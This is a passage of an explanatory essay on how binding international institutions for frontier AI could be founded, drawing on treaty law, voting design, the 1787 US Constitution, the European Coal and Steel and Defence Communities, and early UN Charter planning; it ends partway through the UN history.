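# Founding and designing binding international institutions for AI

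## What makes an international institution binding

An international institution is a body that states create by agreement to handle a shared matter, such as air traffic, epidemics or nuclear safety. Many such bodies can only advise. A binding institution is based on a treaty, which, unlike a declaration or a pledge, creates legal duties between its members. In recent years researchers, campaigners, former world leaders and the heads of AI companies have proposed such an institution for artificial intelligence. Most of them focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some want to prevent superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

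People who propose international AI institutions usually argue that AI resembles an earlier problem, so the new institution should resemble the one created for that problem. Maas and Villalobos's review *International AI Institutions* (2023) found that a large part of the literature calls for some sort of "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Judging such an analogy requires some knowledge of how treaties become binding and how much power states have been willing to give up.

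### One treaty, from draft to exit

Suppose thirty states want to cap training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and want an agency to check the cap. The rules they would follow come mostly from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whether it is called a charter, an accord or anything else.

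The thirty governments send delegates with documents proving they may speak for their states. By default, every state that helped draft the text must agree to adopt it. At an international conference, two thirds of those present and voting are enough, so twenty states could adopt the text over the objections of the other ten. Adoption fixes the wording but doesn't oblige any state to follow it, so the ten lose very little.

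Signature comes next, but in most modern treaties with many parties it means only that a government intends to join later. From then until it makes clear that it will not join, the government must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is limited, because a signatory that rushed through one training run above the cap before the cap applied could argue that it had not defeated the cap's purpose.

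A state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it through ratification. According to the United Nations handbook on treaty clauses, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty will require. In the United States, a president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have voted for it. States that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

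A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. If the text doesn't say when this happens, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. According to the handbook, this default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General, because universal consent is so hard to get. Drafters instead specify how many states must consent. A 1956 convention against slavery required two, and the statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty. The Vienna Convention itself was finished in 1969 but entered into force only in 1980.

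Some treaties also require particular states to join before they enter into force. Rules on how many states, or which ones, must join first are called minimum participation clauses. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs all forty-four states on a list, and it has still not entered into force. If the imaginary compute treaty's clause names the United States and China, either can stop the treaty from ever binding the other twenty-nine states. If it names neither, the treaty may bind twenty states that train no frontier models. Provisional application, in which states agree to follow some or all of the terms before the treaty enters into force, can partly solve this problem.

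A government that likes most of the treaty can try to join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters certain provisions for itself. It might exempt its military computers, for example. The other parties are then free of the same provisions in their dealings with that state. A reservation may not contradict the treaty's object and purpose, and where the treaty founds an organisation, the organisation itself normally has to accept it. Drafters can also forbid reservations, as the International Criminal Court's statute does. That keeps the duties uniform but loses states that would have joined on easier terms.

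States usually withdraw from a treaty under the terms it sets. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party generally cannot leave unless the drafters meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then it must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of a group of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly covered states that want to leave early. None defined when the treaty's purpose would be fulfilled. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A rival outside the treaty could catch up in roughly that time, and members would want to be free to respond. The recommendation depends on construction speeds, which may well change.

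A state can refuse at each of these stages because international law has no legislature above the states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for an outside state without its consent. An amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, unless the treaty provides otherwise, and a treaty that one state obtains from another by unlawful force is void. The main exception is custom, because a rule that begins in a treaty can become general law and bind states that never joined. States that have consented to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and cannot use their own national law as an excuse for failing to.

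The legal remedies for a serious breach of a treaty are weaker than most people would expect. The other parties may together suspend or end the treaty, and if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the rest, each of them may stop complying individually. A compute cap seems to be that sort of treaty, so if one party trained a model far above the cap, all the others would be entitled to resume the race the treaty was meant to stop.

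### How much power states hand over

A state can consent in advance to decisions that others will make later. This gives an institution delegated authority, the power to inspect, decide or punish without asking each member again. Institutions differ greatly in how much of this authority they have.

Forums are the least binding. The G20, a club of large economies, brings governments together to talk and issue joint statements, and a member that ignores a statement breaks no law. An inspectorate such as the IAEA provides verification by sending staff to check that parties are keeping an agreement. Its authority still rests on separate agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not contain the details of nuclear inspections, because each country settled them with the agency.

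The fifteen members of the United Nations Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, including states not on the Council, but governments still have to carry those decisions out. A supranational authority, such as the European Union, can bind member states, and sometimes their companies, without each state's consent. According to the United Nations handbook, the European Community, which the Union later absorbed, could join a treaty on its members' behalf and legislate to implement it without any further vote in national parliaments, though only in fields where the members had transferred authority to it. In a federation, such as the United States, the central government has its own taxes, courts and police, and the member states have given up separate foreign policies.

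One institution can have different amounts of power in different fields. The EU, for example, legislates on trade by majority and on tax by unanimity. Any comparison of an AI body to the EU or the IAEA should therefore specify the subject.

### Voting

Once a body can make decisions, its members have to choose how it votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is a convenient collection of voting rules. A self-described non-expert wrote this rough note in about twenty hours, relying partly on conversations with language models, so its generalisations deserve some caution. Its core idea, from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, is that requiring more votes slows decisions, while requiring fewer increases the danger that a majority will exploit the states it outvotes.

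Under a unanimity rule, every member can veto a decision, so joining is safe, and compliance tends to be high because no member has to carry out a decision it opposed. But decisions are slow, and sometimes members can't reach one at all. Security organisations such as NATO tend to use this rule, which suggests that an AI agency with security duties may struggle to act quickly. Majority voting, the norm in most UN agencies, is much faster, but states that expect to lose votes are more reluctant to join, and those may be the states that matter most.

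Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the weights follow a formula based on the size and openness of each economy. Powerful states like this arrangement but weaker ones resent it, and Forethought reports that compliance tends to be lower. Weighted voting can also give one member an effective veto. Changes to the IMF's founding articles need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block them alone. Other bodies combine different voting rules. The Security Council needs nine votes of fifteen, with none of the five permanent members voting against. The EU's council of ministers normally needs 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population.

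For an AI institution, choosing how to weight votes would come close to choosing who controls it. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in the Korea Times, puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. If votes followed those shares, the United States alone could pass anything that needed a two-thirds majority. Under the IMF's 85 per cent rule, China would be right at the threshold for a veto, and all the countries other than the United States and China could not block a decision even by voting together. With equal votes, the United States would have little influence relative to its capacity, and so little reason to join. Forethought suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, may lack American membership because it refused weighted voting.

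### Joining, complying and going deep enough

Every new international institution needs the states that matter to join and comply, and its duties must be demanding enough to change what those states would otherwise do.

Passing any two of these tests is fairly easy. If the thirty states set their compute cap well above any training run that anyone is planning, they can all join and comply without changing anything. If they set it below the runs already under way, the duty is deep, but the states with the largest computers stay out. Maas and Villalobos report a related complaint, that bodies seeking consensus across a very wide membership move slowly and tend to end in a "lowest-common-denominator" agreement. There is also the opposite complaint, that a small club of like-minded states without China would produce a fractured and ineffective regime. A framework convention tries to get around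 this conflict by having states first sign a treaty of aims and procedures, then negotiate specific duties in later agreements, called protocols.

Compliance is the hardest of the three to secure through drafting, because no world police force exists to enforce a treaty. Founders can hope for a self-enforcing agreement, which each party does better by keeping than by leaving. Finke considers two versions of an AI treaty. In the more hopeful one, the parties jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. In the other, no party can do this, and the great powers comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Finke plans for the second version. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and the first country to build a vastly more capable AI might not expect to need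 them.

### From states to companies

Treaties bind states, but companies train most frontier models, so governments usually apply treaty obligations to companies through national law. A government that ratified the compute treaty would pass a statute requiring any laboratory in its territory to obey the cap, with penalties for violations, and giving its own regulator and the international inspectors a right of entry. Without that statute, a company that exceeded the cap would have broken no law, though the state would be in breach of the treaty. The EU can skip a step because its regulations apply to companies directly.

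Even a sincere agreement between governments can be ineffective if no enforceable rules bind the companies involved. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. As Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes, no American federal law obliges AI companies to report safety incidents to their own government, so Washington may have little to pass on. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House the same month has a similar weakness. President Trump described it as morally binding, but according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, it creates no requirement that the federal government could enforce. A treaty can also exempt companies by design. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to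 limit the effect of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

### What an AI institution would do

The forty-nine proposals that Maas and Villalobos collected have very different jobs in mind for the new body. The review sorts them into seven functions:

- Scientific consensus-building: establish what is known about the technology and its risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
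- Political consensus-building and norm-setting: help governments agree on a response and set informal standards of conduct.
- Coordination of policy and regulation: bring national rules into line with one another.
- Enforcement of standards or restrictions: prevent the making, spread or reckless use of dangerous systems through bans, licences and inspections.
- Stabilisation and emergency response: give early warning of accidents and coordinate the reaction.
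- International joint research: pool money and talent in a shared project, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.
- Distribution of benefits and access: get the technology, or the wealth it produces, to countries that lack it.

Most calls for a binding treaty involve enforcement, which requires a great deal of delegated authority, whereas a scientific panel requires hardly any.

This question matters now because few countries can build frontier AI and, at the start of December 2026, no treaty in force limits its development. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column from the autumn of 2026, calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A treaty would cover nearly all frontier AI development if both countries joined, but would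 miss a large part of it if either refused. The Council of Europe's convention, which has other aims, needs five ratifications to enter into force. In September it had one, from the European Union, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue Washington and Beijing have opened has no enforcement or verification. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the two presidents agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

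## Federal unions: the United States in 1787 and Western Europe in 1950–54

A few groups of states have gone further than treaties and inspectorates and set up a government above themselves. The best-known example is the United States, where thirteen former British colonies replaced a weak league with a federation between 1787 and 1790. In the early 1950s six Western European countries tried a narrower union, putting their coal and steel industries under a common authority but failing to do the same with their armies. Some people who want a binding AI institution see the American convention of 1787 as the model.

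### A league that could not tax

Congress adopted the Articles of Confederation, the league's founding agreement, in 1777, and the last state ratified them in 1781. They look rather like the charter of a strong international organisation. According to the National Constitution Center's *Articles of Confederation (1781)*, each state had one vote in a single-chamber Congress regardless of population, and Congress alone could decide on war and peace. Going to war, making treaties, borrowing money and setting the size of the army all needed nine of the thirteen votes. But Congress couldn't tax anyone, regulate trade between the states or make a state send the money or troops it owed. Any amendment needed the consent of Congress and every state legislature.

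Congress paid for much of the early war by printing paper money. By 1780 the notes had lost so much value that Congress gave them up, and it then depended on the states to pay what it asked of them. On 3 February 1781 it requested a small income of its own, a five per cent duty on most imports until it had paid off the war debt. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024) explains that the Articles took effect less than a month later, so the request became an amendment that all thirteen states had to accept. By the autumn of 1782 twelve had accepted. Rhode Island refused, and in December Virginia withdrew its consent, which ended the proposal.

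Congress tried again in April 1783 with a plan designed to meet likely objections. The duty would expire after twenty-five years, and the proceeds could go only to the war debt. Each state would appoint the collectors in its own ports, though only Congress could dismiss them. No single state could withdraw later, presumably because of what Virginia had done. Congress passed the plan by nine states to one, with Rhode Island against, according to the same centre's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024). But the plan would take effect only when every state had agreed, and New York did not agree. New York City had one of the busiest harbours on the coast, and the state collected duties on goods that people in New Jersey and Connecticut bought. A national duty would have taken that income away.

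Both attempts to introduce the duty failed because of the unanimity rule, as *The Incorporation of State-Guaranteed Rights unto the Confederation Government, 1783–1786* (2024) notes. Winning over Rhode Island would not have been enough, because any state could block the duty for all thirteen, and a state with a busy port had a standing reason to do so.

### Annapolis and Philadelphia

In 1786 Virginia invited the other states to a meeting on trade in Annapolis, Maryland. Each state set its own tariffs and shipping fees, and the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Annapolis Convention of 1786* (2019) calls the tariffs between states the biggest problem of the period, one that contemporaries could not separate from defence. Only Delaware, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia had delegates there in September. Delegates from four other states didn't arrive in time, and Maryland,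 the host, had appointed none. The twelve men present could settle nothing and instead sent Congress a report calling for a convention in Philadelphia the following May to repair the whole federal government, according to the Tax Foundation.

That autumn indebted farmers in Massachusetts took up arms against the state's courts in Shays's Rebellion. Congress had no money to raise troops quickly, and the alarm strengthened the case for a convention. In February 1787 Congress endorsed a convention, but only to revise the Articles.

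The Constitutional Convention sat from 25 May to 17 September 1787. Fifty-five delegates from twelve states attended, and Rhode Island sent none. The delegates agreed at the start to keep the proceedings secret. The minutes recorded each state's vote but not each delegate's, so that delegates could change their minds without embarrassment. The convention could also reopen any question it had already decided. James Madison's notes, the fullest account of the debates, were not published until 1840.

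Secrecy mattered because the delegates exceeded their instructions almost immediately. Virginia's delegation had arrived early and used the wait to draft a plan for a new national government, which it presented on 29 May. If newspapers had printed that plan in June, some legislatures would probably have called their delegates home. Two of New York's three delegates left in July in protest at how far the others were going.

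The Virginia plan gave larger states more votes in both houses of the legislature. Smaller states wanted to keep one vote each, and Delaware's delegates had explicit instructions not to give that up. After weeks of deadlock, the convention adopted a compromise on 16 July by five states to four, with Massachusetts split. Seats in the House of Representatives would be allocated by population, and every state would have two senators. The delegates later guaranteed that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, which gave every state a permanent veto on this one subject.

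Southern delegates wanted to count enslaved people, who could not vote, towards their states' seats in the House. The convention settled on counting three fifths of them, a ratio that Congress had proposed in 1783 for dividing expenses between the states. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia also warned that their states would reject any constitution that allowed Congress to stop the slave trade. They got a ban on any such law before 1808 and a duty on free states to return people who escaped, while northern shipping states got a rule that Congress could pass trade laws by simple majority instead of the two thirds that many southerners wanted. These terms kept the southern states in the union but harmed enslaved people, who had no say in them, and gave slaveholding states extra House seats and presidential votes until the Civil War.

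The most important change for institutional design was that the new government could apply its laws directly to individuals. Under the Articles, Congress asked states for money and could not make them pay. Madison had at first wanted a power to use force against states that failed to meet their obligations, but he told the convention on 31 May that this would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. Under the Constitution, federal officers could instead collect import duties from merchants, and federal courts could try smugglers, without any state's cooperation.

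### Nine states out of thirteen

The delegates also changed the rule for bringing the new system into force. Under Article VII of the Constitution, ratification by nine states was enough to establish it "between the States so ratifying". Specially elected conventions would decide, instead of the state legislatures, which stood to lose power. These changes broke the Articles' rule for amendments. In the *Federalist*, essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay to win over New York, Madison defended the changes by treating the Articles as a treaty. He argued that a breach by one party frees the others, and that several states had broken the Articles many times. Modern treaty law contains a similar rule for serious breaches.

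| State | Ratified | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 7 December 1787 | 30–0 |
| Pennsylvania | 12 December 1787 | 46–23 |
| New Jersey | 18 December 1787 | 38–0 |
| Georgia | 2 January 1788 | 26–0 |
| Connecticut | 9 January 1788 | 128–40 |
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187–168 |
| Maryland | 28 April 1788 | 63–11 |
| South Carolina | 23 May 1788 | 149–73 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57–47 |
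| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194–77 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 |

Five states ratified the Constitution within five weeks, three of them unanimously. In Massachusetts, supporters lacked a majority until they promised to back amendments after ratification. Most of the later conventions also proposed amendments, and the first ten amendments, the Bill of Rights, took effect in 1791.

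New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788, so the Constitution could legally take effect. But a union without Virginia and New York would have lacked more than a quarter of the population, and New York's territory separated New England from the other states. New York's convention had a large majority against ratification. Johnson's *Impost Begat Convention* (2018) traces that majority to the fight over the import duty: the party that had defeated the duty became the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, and the duty's supporters became the Federalists.

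By the time the New York convention voted, the old league was disappearing, and rejecting the Constitution meant being outside the new one. A year earlier, rejection would have kept the old league going. A group led by Melancton Smith, who had sat in the Confederation Congress, switched sides. According to Johnson, they did so to keep New York in the Union. Some of them had hoped to ratify while keeping a right to withdraw. Hamilton asked Madison whether that would work, and Madison replied that a conditional ratification would not make New York a member.

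North Carolina's convention declined to ratify in August 1788, and the new government opened the following spring without it or Rhode Island. North Carolina joined that November. Rhode Island had a particular reason to hold out, because the Constitution forbade states to issue paper money. Small State Big History describes how Rhode Island's legislature had issued paper money and made it a crime to refuse it. The state's long record of refusals earned it the name "Rogue Island", according to Concordia University Irvine. In March 1788 its voters rejected the Constitution by about ten to one, in a referendum that most supporters boycotted.

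Congress at first gave Rhode Island's ships temporary relief from the duties that foreigners paid. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off all trade with the state and demand money from it, while the merchants of Providence, its main port, talked of leaving the state. Under this threat, Rhode Island became the last of the thirteen states to ratify, eleven days after the Senate vote and by a margin of two. The modern rule against treaties obtained by force would probably not have helped it, because a threat to stop trading does not normally count as force.

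### Why the states agreed

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations come from a bargain between politicians under military pressure. Some want to draw on more territory without conquering it, and others give up part of their independence because they fear an outside power or hope to gain from aggression. The United States in 1787 offers evidence for this. British troops still held forts on American soil in breach of the peace treaty, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats, and Congress had an army of well under a thousand men. Georgia, which was fighting the Creek nation, ratified the Constitution unanimously.

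The timing is a problem for Riker's theory. The danger was far greater during the war, when British armies occupied American cities, than in 1787, yet the wartime states agreed only to the Articles. A defender of Riker could reply that the Articles were the wartime bargain and the Constitution repaired it. That is plausible, but the theory then explains less about why the repair took the form it did.

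Charles Beard proposed a different motive in *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution* (1913). He searched Treasury records and found that many of the framers owned government bonds, which would rise in value if a new government could tax and pay its debts. Forrest McDonald's *We the People* (1958) examined the property of the framers and the state convention delegates, and found that the two sides did not divide the way Beard had said. Robert McGuire's statistical work in *To Form a More Perfect Union* (2003) partly revived the argument, finding that, other things equal, bondholders were more likely to vote for ratification, while slaveholders and delegates from areas far from commerce were less likely to. Johnson's account of New York fits a version of the argument in which the interest at stake was the state's customs revenue rather than private fortunes.

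David Hendrickson's *Peace Pact* (2003) and Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) start from the danger that the states posed to one another. On this reading, the thirteen states were close to being separate nations, and the Constitution was a settlement to keep them from splitting into rival blocs and fighting. Settlers from Connecticut and Pennsylvania had already killed each other over land that both states claimed. In 1786 a proposal to give up access to the Mississippi in return for trade with Spain split Congress between North and South, and members on both sides talked of separate confederacies. The Constitution's text also fits this reading. States may not keep troops in peacetime or make agreements with each other without the consent of Congress, they may not tax each other's goods for revenue, and the Supreme Court hears their disputes.

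But the warnings of war between the states came mostly from people who wanted the Constitution, and Hamilton wrote some of the most vivid. The Constitution also failed badly as a peace pact in 1861, when the states went to war over slavery, which the framers had compromised on but not settled.

Economic interests seem to best explain who voted which way within a state, while the fear of disunion explains more of the Constitution's contents. It is hard to learn much more from 1787 alone. The same people used every argument at once, and there is selection bias, since people study the Philadelphia convention largely because it succeeded. Western Europe allows a better test, because the same six governments signed two supranational treaties about a year apart and only one took effect.

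### Coal, steel and an army

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common "High Authority", which other European countries could join. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning office, had drafted the plan with a few colleagues and kept it from most of the government until the last moment. Coal and steel were the materials of war, and Schuman said pooling them would make war between France and Germany materially impossible.

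France asked every country that wanted to take part to accept the principle of a supranational authority before negotiations began. Britain refused and stayed out. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in Paris on 18 April 1951, and it entered into force in July 1952. Because of France's condition, the Community lacked Western Europe's largest coal producer, but none of the governments negotiating the treaty was trying to remove the supranational authority.

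The High Authority had nine members, who could not take instructions from their governments. Its powers over firms were remarkable:

- It could tax coal and steel companies directly, at up to one per cent of the value of their output, without asking any parliament.
- It could demand information from firms, send inspectors and fine those that broke the rules. National courts had to enforce the fines.
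- It could forbid cartels and block mergers.
- If demand collapsed it could set production quotas, but only with the agreement of the governments.

A company could challenge a decision before a new Court of Justice, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote. The levy gave the Community an income that no single member could cut off, which the American Congress had twice failed to get. As in the American federation, the Community's orders went directly to the people who had to obey them.

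Its independence had limits. When a coal glut hit in 1959 the High Authority asked to use its quota powers, and the governments refused.

France and West Germany both had strong reasons to sign. West Germany was still under occupation, and an international body controlled its exports of Ruhr coal. The new Community would replace that body with one in which West Germany was an equal member. France gave up control over its own mines and mills in return for a say over Germany's. Alan Milward, an economic historian, argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that French plans to expand steelmaking depended on secure access to German coal and coke. The United States, which had great influence in both countries, pushed hard for a deal.

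After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States pressed its allies to let West Germany rearm. The French prime minister, René Pleven, responded in October with a plan for a European army that would include German soldiers without creating a German national army. The six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. It provided for mixed forces with a common uniform and budget under a nine-member commissariat, and it had much of the institutional structure of the Coal and Steel Community. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified it. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without debating its substance.

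France had proposed the plan, but its Assembly rejected it for several reasons. Governments had put off the vote for more than two years because their coalitions were divided. The June 1951 election had brought in more than a hundred supporters of Charles de Gaulle, who opposed giving up the French army. The Communists opposed a treaty aimed at the Soviet Union, and the Socialists were split. Britain would not join, so France would have been alone with Germany and four smaller neighbours. Stalin had died in March 1953, and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July. In the spring of 1954 France suffered a decisive defeat in Indochina, which made many deputies less willing to give up French forces.

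These events fit Riker's theory fairly well. The governments signed when the Soviet threat looked most urgent, and the Assembly refused to ratify after the threat had eased. American troops were protecting Western Europe in any case, so France could reject the common army without being left undefended. But threat isn't the whole explanation. Within four months the same Assembly approved West Germany's entry into NATO with its own national army. Many deputies had feared a German army above all, but in the end they accepted one while still refusing to merge the French army into a common force.

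A clause like Article VII of the US Constitution, which required ratification by only nine of the thirteen states, would not have saved the European Defence Community. The four states that had ratified could have started without France, but the treaty's purpose was to integrate German forces with French ones. A minimum participation clause lets a treaty take effect despite a holdout like Rhode Island, but it helps much less when the treaty can't achieve its purpose without the state that refuses.

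### A constitutional convention for AI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the most prominent person to have linked 1787 with AI. According to Lepore's *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, in 2016 Altman read Madison's notes on the convention and told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. No such board was created.

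Altman returned to the idea in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, while discussing who decides what AI systems may say and do (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Altman's "platonic ideal" is for everyone on earth to deliberate in something like the Constitutional Convention and agree on overall rules, which OpenAI and other developers would then build into their systems. Countries could have their own versions within those rules, and users their own preferences. Altman called this "impractical as stated" but was looking for something close to it. Altman also rejected handing the job to the United Nations and accepting whatever came back, arguing that the companies are responsible for their systems and know more about what is coming.

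Altman takes from Philadelphia the idea of a conversation in which people weigh objections and nobody gets everything they want. His version has no states, treaty or ratification. *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (Guerreschi, 2023) presents this as a call by Altman to convene a global constituent assembly, which goes well beyond what he said.

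Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist who runs the Geneva-based Trustless Computing Association, has made the fullest attempt to copy the American procedure. The 2023 text planned a two-month assembly in Geneva in 2025, under election rules that a varied group of countries would agree on first. In Guerreschi and Savio's *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, as few as seven states would start the process, as five did at Annapolis, and recruit dozens more. The assembly would then write a charter that becomes binding once 65 per cent of the participating states ratify it. With thirteen states, that would be nine, the number required by Article VII of the US Constitution. No state would have a veto at any stage.

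Two features of the 1787 process are missing. Guerreschi and Savio write that state legislatures ratified the Constitution, but the framers bypassed the legislatures because they expected resistance there. Guerreschi also wants an open process with wide public participation online, whereas the delegates in Philadelphia bargained in secret. The public took part afterwards, by electing the state conventions that ratified the Constitution. An open assembly might well produce a charter that more people trust, but its members would find it harder to abandon a position they had defended in public.

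The LessWrong post *Does AI governance needs a "Federalist papers" debate?* (2025) asks whether people who want strong AI institutions should negotiate with those who fear tyranny, as the Federalists did with their opponents. The comparison is fair, since the promise of amendments won over Massachusetts during ratification. Forethought has sketched a one-month convention on the challenges of an "intelligence explosion", meaning extremely rapid technological progress driven by AI. The United States would pause frontier development for the month, and other countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates, but the United States would probably still have the final say. Forethought compares this to the founding of the United Nations, not to the Philadelphia convention. It also notes that most of the work on a new constitution usually happens well before the convention meets, and Virginia's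 early draft is a good example.

The main objection to the 1787 model is that the thirteen states were already close to being one country. They had just won a war together, and they had a Congress, a common army of sorts, a shared debt and a perpetual league that gave Congress control of foreign policy. Most of their leaders shared a language and a legal tradition. John Jay made this point in the second *Federalist* essay to argue that union was natural. The United States, China and the 190 or so other countries have no comparable ties to one another.

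Guerreschi does not answer this directly, but the proposals contain a partial reply. *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva* accepts that states are far more unequal today than in 1787 and would give extra votes to richer, more populous and more powerful ones. Guerreschi argues that the process should end with the great powers' approval, because requiring it at the start gives each of them a veto. Guerreschi says such a veto killed the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* (2024) adds an incentive to join early. Early members would share in a public AI laboratory costing more than $15 billion, which they would start building before the superpowers joined. China and the United States could join only together, so that neither would have to fear the other getting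 in first.

The proposers could draw more support from this history than they have. If Hendrickson and Deudney are right, the American states were less of a nation than the objection assumes and joined partly because they feared one another, as governments in an AI race also do. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community had no common language or congress, and Germany had been at war with all the others five years before Schuman spoke. A shared past doesn't seem to be necessary for a supranational authority, at least one confined to two industries. The Defence Community is a less encouraging precedent. Washington and Beijing increasingly treat advanced AI as a matter of military power, and the six governments failed to establish a common authority over military power even though they trusted one another far more than Washington and Beijing do. The outside threat Riker emphasizes is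 also missing, because a worldwide institution has no outside enemy unless its members come to see AI itself as one.

The order of joining is a bigger problem. The first nine states to ratify in 1788 included populous Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, and they could start a government that the others would find hard to stay out of, because they were neighbours and trading partners. A group of seven countries without frontier AI has little that the United States needs. The International Criminal Court shows that small states and campaigners can launch a major treaty, as Guerreschi (2024) argues in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, but the United States, China and Russia have never joined it. Weighted votes would not obviously attract the United States either. The initiative would weight them by population and GDP, and the United States has about 4 per cent of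 the world's people and a quarter of its output, both far below its share of AI computing capacity.

The 2024 plan aimed for three to seven founding states by that December. It reported meetings with interested governments, mostly African and European, but named none that had joined. Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, still used the American and Swiss federations as models, but with more power for China and the United States for the sake of "geopolitical realism". A year later Guerreschi wrote that a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would not matter unless those two signed it, and that everything was in the hands of two men. The Coalition, which Guerreschi leads, now spends its small budget trying to reach President Trump's advisers. Late in 2026 it reported working channels to four of the twelve advisers it had chosen.

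## The United Nations Charter, 1941–45

Fifty governments signed the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, two months after their conference opened. Two months is very quick for a worldwide organisation with the power to bind its members, but American officials had started planning in 1939, and the main Allied powers had agreed on most of the text before the delegates arrived. Everyone involved had also seen the League of Nations fail.

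### The League of Nations

During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson asked about 150 scholars to prepare for the peace talks, and their work included plans for a League of Nations meant to prevent future wars. The League's founding agreement became part of the Treaty of Versailles, so the United States could join only with a two-thirds vote in the Senate, as with any treaty. Wilson, a Democrat, asked voters in the November 1918 elections for a Congress that would support these plans, but the Republicans won both chambers.

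Many Republicans objected to a clause in which members of the League of Nations promised to defend one another against aggression, because they thought it could draw the United States into wars that Congress had not chosen. Their leaders offered to accept the treaty with reservations, but Wilson told Democrats to vote against that version. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favor of it, seven votes short of the required two thirds, and the United States never joined the League.

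The League's own rules were weak too. Its Council normally needed every member's consent, in most cases including that of the state accused of causing the trouble. The National WWII Museum recounts that in the 1930s the League repeatedly failed to stop Japanese, Italian and German expansion, and all three countries left. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted trade with Italy but kept selling it oil, partly because American companies could have replaced their supplies.

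### Planning in wartime

The State Department set up its first committee on post-war problems on 27 December 1939, two years before the United States entered the war, according to the United Nations' *Preparatory Years*. The committee soon lapsed, and serious work began in early 1942 under Leo Pasvolsky, an economist who advised the secretary of state. A special subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, and President Franklin Roosevelt received a preliminary draft in March 1943. Officials then rewrote it repeatedly. By 29 December 1943, sixteen months before the San Francisco conference, it had the main parts of the later Charter: a small council for security matters in which the four leading Allies each had a veto, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

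Public commitments came more slowly. In January 1942, twenty-six states at war with Germany, Italy or Japan signed the Declaration by United Nations, promising to keep fighting together and make no separate peace. They did not promise to create a new organisation. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China made that commitment in Moscow on 30 October 1943.

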